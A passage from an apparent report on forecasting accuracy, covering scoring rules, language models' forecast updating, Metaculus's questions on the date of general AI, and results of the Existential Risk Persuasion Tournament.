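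No contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can fully remove the problem, because it has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can state any of infinitely many probabilities. Honesty therefore can't always be strictly better than every alternative. The proposed remedy is a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two entrants, each one's chance is one half plus half of her lead in Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% would have a 48.5% chance of winning if the event happens and a 58.5% chance if it doesn't. If her 80% is correct, her average chance is 50.5%. She has no reason to lie, but the lottery hardly favours the better forecaster. Holding one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries would favour her more. With enough questions, the best forecaster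 almost certainly wins. However, this version guarantees honesty only if news about one question wouldn't change anybody's forecast on another.

Even when entrants are honest, the winner of a large contest may not be among the best forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. When two contestants' typical errors differed by five points, the more accurate one won a head-to-head match about three times in four. But the winner of the tournament was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best forecasters never won.

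Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time, and her squared errors over 100 questions add up to exactly 25. A forecaster who says 30% or 70% at random averages 29, with a standard deviation of 2. About one in forty such forecasters will beat 25 by luck, so a large field will contain several. Luck cannot improve a perfect forecaster's score, because it is always 25.

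The effect weakens when nobody is very accurate. With typical errors of 15 to 45 points, better forecasters were more likely to win, though the winners were still less concentrated among the most accurate forecasters than one might expect. Aldous also notes that the model treats people's errors as independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction. He suggests that picking superforecasters by their scores deserves some scrutiny.

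*Small steps to accuracy* split each tournament volunteer's questions at random and found a correlation of 0.75 between standardised scores on the two halves. Luck alone would give a correlation near zero. A high score over many questions was therefore good evidence of skill, effort or both, but finishing first was much weaker evidence of being the best forecaster.

### Why the size of an update is a poor measure of skill

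One way to rank forecasters is by how far they move towards the truth when they receive evidence. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, tested this measure on seven language models, not on people. They used 40 resolved yes-or-no questions from the prediction market site Manifold. Each model forecast each question four times: with no evidence, with neutral background, with a short summary of facts, and with a full briefing. The *update slope* is the average rise per step in the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, computed by fitting a straight line.

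A forecaster who starts near the truth can't rise far. Call her first probability for the actual outcome a. In a straight-line fit to four equally spaced points, the slope is −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 times the four values, added together. If her forecasts never move away from the truth, the slope is largest when she stays at a for two steps and then jumps to 1, which gives

slope ≤ 0.4 × (1 − a).

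She can achieve at most 20 points per step starting from 50%, and at most 4 starting from 90%. This limit is arithmetic and applies to people as much as to language models, so comparing raw slopes puts anyone with a good prior at a disadvantage. The limit doesn't explain why these models differed, because all of them were far below it. In one of two further sets of 40 questions, the relation between starting point and slope changed sign.

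When Jenkins and Cardei adjusted for the accuracy of the first forecast, the link between early updating and final accuracy became about three times as strong. This makes sense if models with poor first forecasts had more room to update but often still ended up with less accurate final forecasts. About 85% of the variation in final Brier scores came from differences between questions, and only 0.5% came from differences between models.

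The measure also depends on who picks the evidence. In one version of the experiment, the language model that wrote the briefings had each question's outcome and instructions not to reveal it, while in the other it didn't have the outcome. The forecasting models first gave the actual outcome a probability of about 52% in both versions. After the briefings, this rose to 69% when the writer had the outcome and 57% when it didn't. The update slopes were roughly four times as large when the writer had the outcome, although an audit found explicit hints of the outcome in fewer than 2% of cases. A writer with the outcome may have favoured evidence for the right answer, or one without it may have found weaker evidence, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Anybody who tests forecasters on past events faces the same difficulty, because whoever assembles the news file usually knows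 what happened.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave language models dated news items on 203 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. They compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the human crowd's forecast over the same period, rather than with outcomes. The models mostly moved too little. In the main test, the best model matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) only about 35% of the time. When the researchers asked only which way the forecast should move, the best result was about 49%, so the models were better at judging the direction of an update than at turning it into numbers. The two larger reasoning models did worse when they were also given all the earlier news.

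Small updates therefore did not mean the same thing for these models as for Good Judgment's volunteers, whose small updates followed good first forecasts. The comparison also assumes that the crowd moved by the right amount, so a model that correctly ignored an overblown headline would get a worse score. The models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how the strongest current systems update.

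## Metaculus's questions on the date of general AI

Most of the geopolitical tournament's questions closed within months, but Metaculus, a forecasting site that anyone can join, has had two questions about general AI open since 2020. About 1,900 people have forecast the harder one. News reports tend to treat the median forecasts as predictions of human-like AI, as in The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The forecast behind that headline was for a narrower event, the announcement of one system that could pass four particular tests.

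### The two sets of criteria

A user listed as Anthony posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) in January of that year, and Matthew Barnett posted *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) in August. Both questions ask for a date, and both require a single system that meets four criteria:

| Type of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
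| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Average 90% on a set of exam questions from many subjects, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark at the first attempt |
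| Play or assembly | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Given suitable robot hardware and written instructions, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari |

In a Turing test, judges converse with people and machines and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a contest of this type. Winograd schemas are sentences with a pronoun that a reader needs some common sense to interpret.

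The system also has to be unified, so a bundle of specialised programs doesn't count. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects it sees in the game.

Either question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a credible statement by developers that their system meets the criteria. The author and two AI experts of his choice can also decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes much later. A forecaster can therefore sensibly put some probability on dates that have already passed.

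Metaculus has edited both questions while people were forecasting them. A 2023 reprint of the first, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, a limit that Metaculus later dropped. The general question used to require at least 75% on every subject in the exam set as well as the 90% average. A mirror on another forecasting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, still has the 75% minimum, but Metaculus had removed it from the original by March 2026, according to the stored copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. Both edits made the criteria easier to meet, so forecasts from before and after them are about slightly different events.

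### What is still unmet

The general question was still open on Metaculus in early December 2026, with a median forecast of 15 April 2030. The weak question was open when last checked, in the second half of 2026.

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the University of Pennsylvania, counted three of the four weak criteria as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which leaves only the Atari game. The question requires a single model to meet all four criteria, but that is probably a minor obstacle, since later models can usually do what earlier ones did.

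The Turing test is more disputable. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes it as the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. Metaculus's administrators have pointed out that judges in past Loebner contests gave the chatbots Winograd schemas, which suggests that fooling people in casual conversation isn't enough.

The Montezuma's Revenge requirement may be unmet mainly because nobody has published an attempt under the question's conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments that an agent has to explore without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Such a system might well get through 24 rooms of an old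 Atari game, but the question requires a demonstration or a credible statement about that game, and AI companies have little reason to supply either.

The most likely obstacle in the general question is having a robot assemble the model Ferrari. AGI Society lists Astra's results in reasoning, computer use, software, science and professional work. They include a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, but no test in which a robot assembles anything.

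### When the criteria and the word part ways

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI after Astra's release, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society points out, and no test of AGI is generally accepted. Within days, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. A stronger internal model had found the solution, and Astra had helped to formalise it. Others were unconvinced that Astra was AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation.

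None of this resolves either question. A developer's statement counts only if it is about the listed criteria, and Brockman's wasn't. Someone who agrees with him will think the general question now depends mostly on when a robot can assemble a model kit.

Conversely, a system could pass all four weak tests and still be unable to do an ordinary office job for a week. In 2020 a good score on Winograd schemas looked like evidence of common sense, but developers have since raised scores on many tests without necessarily producing the general ability the tests were meant to indicate.

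It is also unclear how many forecasters read the detailed resolution criteria. If some predict when those criteria will be met and others predict when AGI as they understand it will arrive, the community median mixes predictions of different events. Metaculus will eventually score them all by the listed criteria.

### How Metaculus scores a date

All the platform's scores derive from the log score. The *Baseline score* compares a forecast with a flat one. On a yes-or-no question, if p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome,

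Baseline = 100 × (1 + log₂ p).

A forecast of 50% earns 0. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 80% earns +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. For a date,

Baseline = 50 × ln(f / b),

where f is the density that the forecaster gave to the actual date and b is the density of a flat forecast. Twice the flat density earns +35, and ten times the flat density earns +115. Metaculus adds a thin flat layer to every curve and limits how sharp a curve can be, so scores for dates stay between −230 and +183.

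The *Peer score* compares a forecaster with everybody else on the same question. For a date,

Peer = 50 × (ln f − the average of ln f among the other forecasters).

On yes-or-no questions, the multiplier is 100 and the scores use probabilities instead of densities. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so, like the standardised scores in the geopolitical tournament, they can't show whether the forecasters as a group did badly. Suppose only two people forecast a date, and they gave the actual date 0.3 and 0.1 times the flat density. Their Baseline scores are −60 and −115, both poor, but the first forecaster still gets a Peer score of +55. If they had instead given it 3 times and 1 times the flat density, the first forecaster's Peer score would also have been +55.

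Both scores are averages over the time a question is scheduled to be open. As in the geopolitical tournament, a forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, but here the time before her first forecast scores zero. In Metaculus's five-day example, a forecaster skips the first day and then has daily Baseline scores of −32, +49, +49 and +68, so her final score is +27. Her *coverage*, the share of the question's lifetime for which she had a forecast standing, is 80%.

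If a question resolves early, the score for the remaining time until its scheduled close is also zero. Each day then has the same weight no matter when the question resolves, which removes the incentive to overstate the chance of an early "yes".

The same rule removes almost all of the reward on the AGI questions. According to Metaculus, the weak question opened on 18 January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200. If it resolved in September 2027, only 7.6 of its 180 scheduled years would count, or about 4%. A forecaster who entered the best possible curve on the first day and kept it would finish below +8 instead of at +183. Somebody who entered that curve in December 2026 would get less than +1. The points therefore give people very little reason to forecast these questions carefully, though they may have other reasons.

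Metaculus also computes *spot scores*, which use only the forecast in place at one chosen moment. For the weak question, that moment was 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened and several months before OpenAI announced GPT-3.

These scores can't be calculated until the question has a resolution date, but elapsed time already allows a partial check. The 2023 median for weakly general AI was January 2026, which means a 50% chance by then. That month passed with the question still open. As a yes-or-no forecast, 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, while a forecast of 10% gets 0.01. The likelihood ratio favours the 10% forecast by 0.9 to 0.5, or less than 2 to 1. This check is provisional, because a later ruling could still set the resolution date before January 2026.

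### The record on AI questions that have resolved

By 2023, Metaculus had a record on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. The *community prediction*, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.207 on the 0-to-1 scale. A second aggregate, the *Metaculus prediction*, gave more weight to forecasters with good records and moved the result further from 50%. It scored 0.182. Forecasting 50% on every question would have scored 0.25.

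The community's lead over a constant forecast of 50% is fairly small, possibly because AI questions are hard. If an event's true probability is between 30% and 70%, even a forecaster who knows that probability will on average score worse than 0.207. The sample is also small. If squared errors typically vary by 0.2 from one question to the next, the standard error of an average over 64 questions is 0.025, so the community's lead is less than two standard errors. The community's score across all subjects was clearly better at the time, although people who read it off the site got different figures, 0.126 and 0.092.

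For questions with numerical answers, including dates, the record uses the continuous ranked probability score, rescaled so that each question's whole range has length 1. Lower is better, and the community prediction scored 0.096 while the Metaculus prediction scored 0.103. A flat forecast would score 0.083 if the answer lay exactly in the middle of the range and 0.333 if it lay at either end, so how good 0.096 is depends on where the answers fell. The community prediction also did better on the log score, where higher is better, with 0.969 against 0.842.

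The aggregate that did better on yes-or-no questions did worse on numerical ones. On the worst numerical questions, the community's curves were already overconfident, and the adjustment that helped with yes-or-no questions made them more overconfident. AGI forecasts also spread probability over a numerical range, so they may have the same problem.

Another problem with using this record to judge AGI forecasts is that a question asking when something will happen, if it stays open until the event, enters the record only afterwards. The record therefore over-represents events that happened sooner than forecasters expected and still lacks those that are running late. This can make the crowd's forecasts look too late even if they were right on average.

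### The medians since 2020

These are dated readings of the community medians for the two questions:

| Reading | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| 22 February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 5 September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
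| 13 October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 | Metaculus |

The reading for 26 July 2026 also has an archive date of 26 October, so the fall since June took between five weeks and four months.

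Between 2020 and 2023 the weak median moved about 24 years earlier, mostly in a single year. It then moved later by about nine months per year until the summer of 2026. The general median has moved less steadily. Between February 2025 and December 2026 it moved three and a half years later, then returned to within two weeks of where it started.

The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. In June 2026, the middle half of the general forecast ran from March 2029 to June 2041, according to Metaculus.

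### Does a steady drift show bad reasoning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that slow and predictable updating is a sign of poor reasoning, and has wondered whether a Metaculus forecast of its own forecast in three years' time would be saner than the current one. The principle behind the complaint is that a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later:

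P(today) = expected value of P(later).

Gregory Lewis replied that the rule fixes only the average, so most paths can still drift the same way. His example is Emmanuel Macron's re-election as president of France in 2022. Somebody who gave it a 60% chance should have expected that the next piece of news would probably favour Macron. If good news would have raised the forecast to 63% and bad news would have lowered it to 54%, the rule requires good news to have been twice as likely as bad, since two thirds of 63 plus one third of 54 is 60.

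Suppose that AGI has a constant *hazard rate* of 10%, meaning that in every year that begins without AGI there is a 10% chance that it arrives. The chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is 0.9 to the power t, which falls to one half after 6.6 years. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still 6.6 years away because the hazard rate hasn't changed, so the median date has slipped by exactly one year. At the start of any year without AGI, a forecaster who knows the hazard rate can predict that there is a 90% chance of this slip.

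Her probabilities still obey the rule. She starts with a 65.1% chance of AGI within ten years. If AGI hasn't arrived after a year, nine years remain and her probability falls to 61.3%. There is a 90% chance of that and a 10% chance that AGI arrives and her probability rises to 100%, so her expected probability is 65.1%. Her average date also obeys the rule. If arrivals count at the end of the year, the average date starts out ten years away. A year later, there is a 10% chance that it is one year from the start and a 90% chance that it is eleven, and these average to ten. The rule doesn't apply to medians, which Metaculus displays most prominently.

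This explains the weak question quite well between 2023 and June 2026. The median slipped by nine months a year rather than twelve, which is consistent with a hazard that rises somewhat over time. It can't explain the years from 2020 to 2023, when the median moved much earlier, because uneventful time pushes the median later.

Lewis's argument can also explain a drift towards earlier dates, though for a different reason. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to 2030 and a 30% chance to 2070, so her average date is 2042. Her average will usually move earlier as the evidence gradually favours 2030, but it will sometimes move much later.

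But the rule limits how often a forecaster who obeys it can be this surprised. If in early 2020 she gave weakly general AI a 10% chance of arriving by January 2026, her chance of ever reaching 50% was at most 10/50, or one in five, because otherwise her expected future probability would have been above 10%. If she had started at 2%, the limit would have been one in 25, and her move to 50% would be much stronger evidence that her first forecast was poor. In either case, the early drift looks more like a response to a large surprise that hit everybody at once as language models improved than like a general habit of updating too slowly.

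The crowd then moved towards the people who had expected AGI early, but Lewis gives a reason not to treat this as proof of their skill. If ten events each have a 90% chance of happening, a crowd that says 90% is well calibrated and a forecaster who says 99% is overconfident. If nine of the events happen, the crowd moves towards the forecaster on those nine as the evidence comes in, but her Brier score is still worse, at 0.098 against the crowd's 0.090 on the 0-to-1 scale.

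### Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's test, which the study of the geopolitical tournament's volunteers applied to whole questions, can also be applied to part of a path. Measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a forecaster who obeys the rule,

expected sum of squared changes = expected fall in p(1 − p).

If her next probability averages p, its expected squared change from p is the average of its square minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is the same, because the unsquared terms cancel. Adding up the steps gives the equation for a longer path.

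A forecast that goes from 20% to 40%, then 30%, then 60% has squared changes of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09, for a total movement of 0.14. Its uncertainty rises from 0.16 to 0.24, so the reduction in uncertainty is −0.08. Movement exceeds that reduction by 0.14 − (−0.08) = 0.22. This excess should be zero on average, so 0.22 looks like a lot of movement for very little learning.

A single path like this is weak evidence, though, because a perfect forecaster also gets large excesses. Suppose she correctly gives an event a 20% chance and then learns whether it happened. If it didn't, her squared change is 0.04 and her uncertainty falls by 0.16, so the excess is −0.12. If it did, her squared change is 0.64 with the same fall in uncertainty, so the excess is +0.48. Her average excess is 0.8 × (−0.12) + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0, but one time in five she gets an excess more than twice the one in the example.

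Metaculus's readings allow a rough version of the test. In 2023, The Decoder reported that the community gave weakly general AI a 50% chance of arriving by January 2026. By September 2025 the probability was about 25%, as Metaculus showed 10 January 2026 as the lower quartile. The month then passed without a resolution, so the probability fell to about zero. The squared changes add up to 0.125 and uncertainty fell by 0.25, so the excess is −0.125. For general AI by April 2030, the community was at 50% in February 2025, roughly a third in October 2025 (interpolating between the quartiles) and 50% again in December 2026. Uncertainty didn't fall overall, and the excess is about +0.06.

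The first of these paths shows too little movement, as a crowd that updates too slowly from a good starting point should, but a perfect forecaster who was at 25% in September 2025 would have ended with the same excess of −0.125 three times in four. The median can also move because different people are forecasting, even if nobody changes their mind. The weak question had about 20 participants at the start, 747 in 2023 and about 1,800 in 2026. A proper test of Metaculus's updating would average the excess over hundreds of resolved questions, preferably following the same individuals throughout.

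## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: near-term scores and long-term beliefs

Metaculus's questions on general AI can't be scored until somebody rules that the criteria have been met. Questions about a model's score on a named test by a named date resolve much sooner. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of this kind from the platform Hypermind. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual result was 50.3%, about what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, they expected 57% and the best model scored 67.5%. Image classifiers' resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, however, improved more slowly than they expected.

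Steinhardt scored a second round in 2023 and included forecasts from other groups, among them the participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had ended in October 2022. He ranked Metaculus's crowd first and himself a close second, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters, and Hypermind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project helps to run, organised the tournament. The XPT included questions about benchmarks, but its main subject was the chance of global catastrophe and human extinction by 2100. The institute hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future.

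### Participants, questions and stages

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reverses these two numbers. But Hadshar's companion post on AI risk lists answers from 88 superforecasters to a single question, so there must have been more than 80 superforecasters.

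The experts mostly worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate at universities, research labs and think tanks. Only about 30 were AI experts, and they weren't a random sample of the field. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited two figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

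The tournament had 59 questions, many of them covering several dates between 2024 and 2100. Every participant had to forecast the main risks. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the economist who led the study, explained that each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate and revision. Finally, every team saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise once more. Participants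 typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and could win prizes for persuasive written arguments as well as for accuracy.

This design produced a good record of priors and updates only for the long-run questions. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people had forecast the shorter-run questions both early and late, so the organisers reported only final forecasts for those. The geopolitical tournament could score first and last forecasts separately, but in this one nobody can yet score most of the questions that have both early and late forecasts.

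Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after four months of argument, neither side had materially moved the other on the long-run questions. They find this puzzling if the participants were updating by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for confirmation of their views when there is little danger of being proved wrong. Even under Bayes' rule, though, two people who assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence can discuss it for months and still disagree.

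Participants also had practical complaints. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he also said he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he dealt with only a small share of the participants. Others recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates they knew only by username.

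### Scoring forecasts about 2100

The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions due by 2030, to be paid after the due date. For questions with later dates, they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the basic version in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. The organisers randomly divide forecasters with strong records into two teams and give both teams the same question, such as the chance of a great-power war by 2050. Each team tries to predict the median of the other team's forecasts, and its score depends on how close it gets. The teams can get their scores within days instead of waiting until 2050.

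Whether this makes people report what they believe depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose that a forecaster reports r, that the other team's median turns out to be m, and that her penalty is the squared gap. Then

expected penalty = (r − expected m)² + variance of m.

A forecaster can't affect the variance, so she does best by reporting the median she expects from the other team. This matches her own belief only if she expects the other team to arrive, on average, at the same number.

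She should expect this when the teams have the same information, can't communicate, and are trying hard to find the right answer. Working out the right answer is then also the best way to predict the other team. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice people can coordinate on without talking because each expects the others to pick it.

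But it isn't the only possible one. If everybody expects everybody else to say 5%, each of them does best by reporting 5%, whatever they believe. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the rules have to make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. Random assignment and separate teams help prevent collusion. Lazy guessing is harder to prevent when forecasters can copy an obvious published number.

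A forecaster who has noticed something the others have missed also has a reason to leave it out of her report. Suppose the public evidence supports 2%, but she has another argument that raises her estimate to 10%. If she thinks a quarter of the other team has thought of it too, she should still expect their median to be about 2%, because a minority of high answers has little effect on a median. She therefore gets the best score by reporting 2%. If she were scored against the real outcome with a Brier score, she would do best by reporting 10%. Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement rather than honesty unless skilled people share their evidence.

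Some experimental evidence supports the method. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other forecasters' answers and some to predict outcomes under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. The researchers could measure accuracy only on questions that resolved soon enough to score, so the result provides little evidence about forecasts for the end of the century.

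The XPT used a variant that avoids part of the problem. According to Hadshar, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. The reciprocal score was based on their predictions of others' forecasts, so participants could state an unusual view without losing points. But they also gained nothing directly by thinking carefully about their own forecasts. The score was more useful for testing forecasters than for encouraging honesty, since an organiser could give more weight to people who predicted others well.

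The best predictors of other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the superforecasters, the median chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, but it was 0.088% for the fifth with the highest reciprocal scores. Among the AI experts it was 3% overall and 0.24% for the top fifth, who were only five people. (Extinction here included any fall in the human population below 5,000.)

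Hadshar suggests that if reciprocal scores track accuracy, readers should give these lower estimates more weight. But participants with low estimates may have found it easier to predict the others because people tend to assume that others think as they do, and most participants were superforecasters or experts with fairly low estimates. The results fit this explanation quite well. Superforecasters beat experts at predicting superforecasters but not at predicting experts, and Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

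### The 38 questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, where the total presumably counts each date separately. The resolved questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them and published a summary in 2025, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

The summary reports forecasters' accuracy relative to one another, in standard deviations. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them around the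 3rd percentile.

To assess the forecasters as a whole, the Institute also tested two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, failed to beat either algorithm.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The medians didn't beat trend extrapolation, but there is weak evidence that they may have done slightly better than a forecast of no change. Taking a median cancels out errors that people make in opposite directions, but not errors that most of them share.

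The algorithms did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Such questions also do little to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1% and 5% differ by only 0.0024 in Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. The similar scores of the two groups are therefore less informative than they would be on 38 harder questions.

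Superforecasters and experts tied overall, but both made some large errors. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

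The experts expected more change than the generalists did in both AI and climate technology. This made the experts more accurate in AI, where both groups expected too little progress, but less accurate in climate technology. An average over the two fields therefore can't show which group to trust about AI.

### Four results in AI

The Institute published the probabilities that each group gave to the actual results on four AI questions. Three were about the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth was about when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

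| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| All four, multiplied | 0.0031% | 0.20% | 65 |

If the ratios for the four results can legitimately be multiplied, together they favour the experts' probabilities by 65 to 1. Someone who initially thought the superforecasters were ten times as likely as the experts to be right about AI progress would then favour the experts by more than six to one.

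But the four results had a common cause, which was that language models improved faster than most people expected. The participants also gave all their forecasts by October 2022, so they could not revise one forecast after seeing the result of another. The figure of 65 is therefore probably too high.

As an extreme case, suppose both groups thought that any AI capable of winning Olympiad gold would certainly also produce the other three results. Then the probability of all four equals the probability of the gold medal, and the ratio is 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1. If both groups saw the results as partly linked, and to a similar degree, the ratio is somewhere between 3.7 and 65.

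Even that range depends on an assumption about how the groups saw the links between the results. If the experts thought the results independent and the superforecasters thought them completely linked, the experts gave what happened a probability of 0.20% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the evidence would favour the superforecasters by more than 11 to 1. That combination of views isn't very plausible, but the four separate probabilities don't rule it out. To avoid the ambiguity, a tournament would have to ask for the joint probability or let people revise their remaining forecasts after each result.

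The experts did better than the superforecasters, but the results surprised them too. They gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance, with an average of 24.6%, against 9.7% for the superforecasters. They had also received a warning, since the jump on MATH that Steinhardt's forecasters underestimated came at the end of June 2022, as the tournament was getting under way. Some teams argued that recent progress had beaten predictions, but other participants suspected hype.

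The large gap between the groups on these questions is a little odd, because the tournament's original report found little or no difference between their forecasts of AI performance on the same three benchmarks in 2030. That passage, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, may describe typical forecasts, while the probabilities in the table depend on how much each group allowed for an unusually high score. Two forecasters with the same median can give tail probabilities that differ by a factor of three, and their log scores will differ if the outcome falls in the tail.

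Spending on AI surprised the superforecasters as well. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. By the summer of 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

### Dates for advanced AI

The tournament's question about advanced AI required a single system to meet four criteria. These were very similar to the criteria in Metaculus's general question, except that Montezuma's Revenge replaced the model Ferrari. Hadshar ranks the tournament's criteria as harder to meet than those in Metaculus's weak question and easier than those in its general one.

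| Group | Number answering | Median date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035–2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| AI experts | 9 | 2046 | 2029–2100 |

When the tournament closed on 31 October 2022, Metaculus's medians were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the general one. Both tournament groups therefore gave later dates for their event than Metaculus gave for a harder one, so differing definitions don't explain the disagreement. The forecasts can't be scored until a system meets the criteria.

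Discussion brought the superforecasters closer to each other on this question. The spread of their median dates shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. With nine experts, one or two people could have caused the experts' increase.

A second question, with a fixed deadline, was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligent machines, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, and the AI experts gave it 9%. The figures were 20.5% and 46% by 2050, and 74.8% and 87% by 2100.

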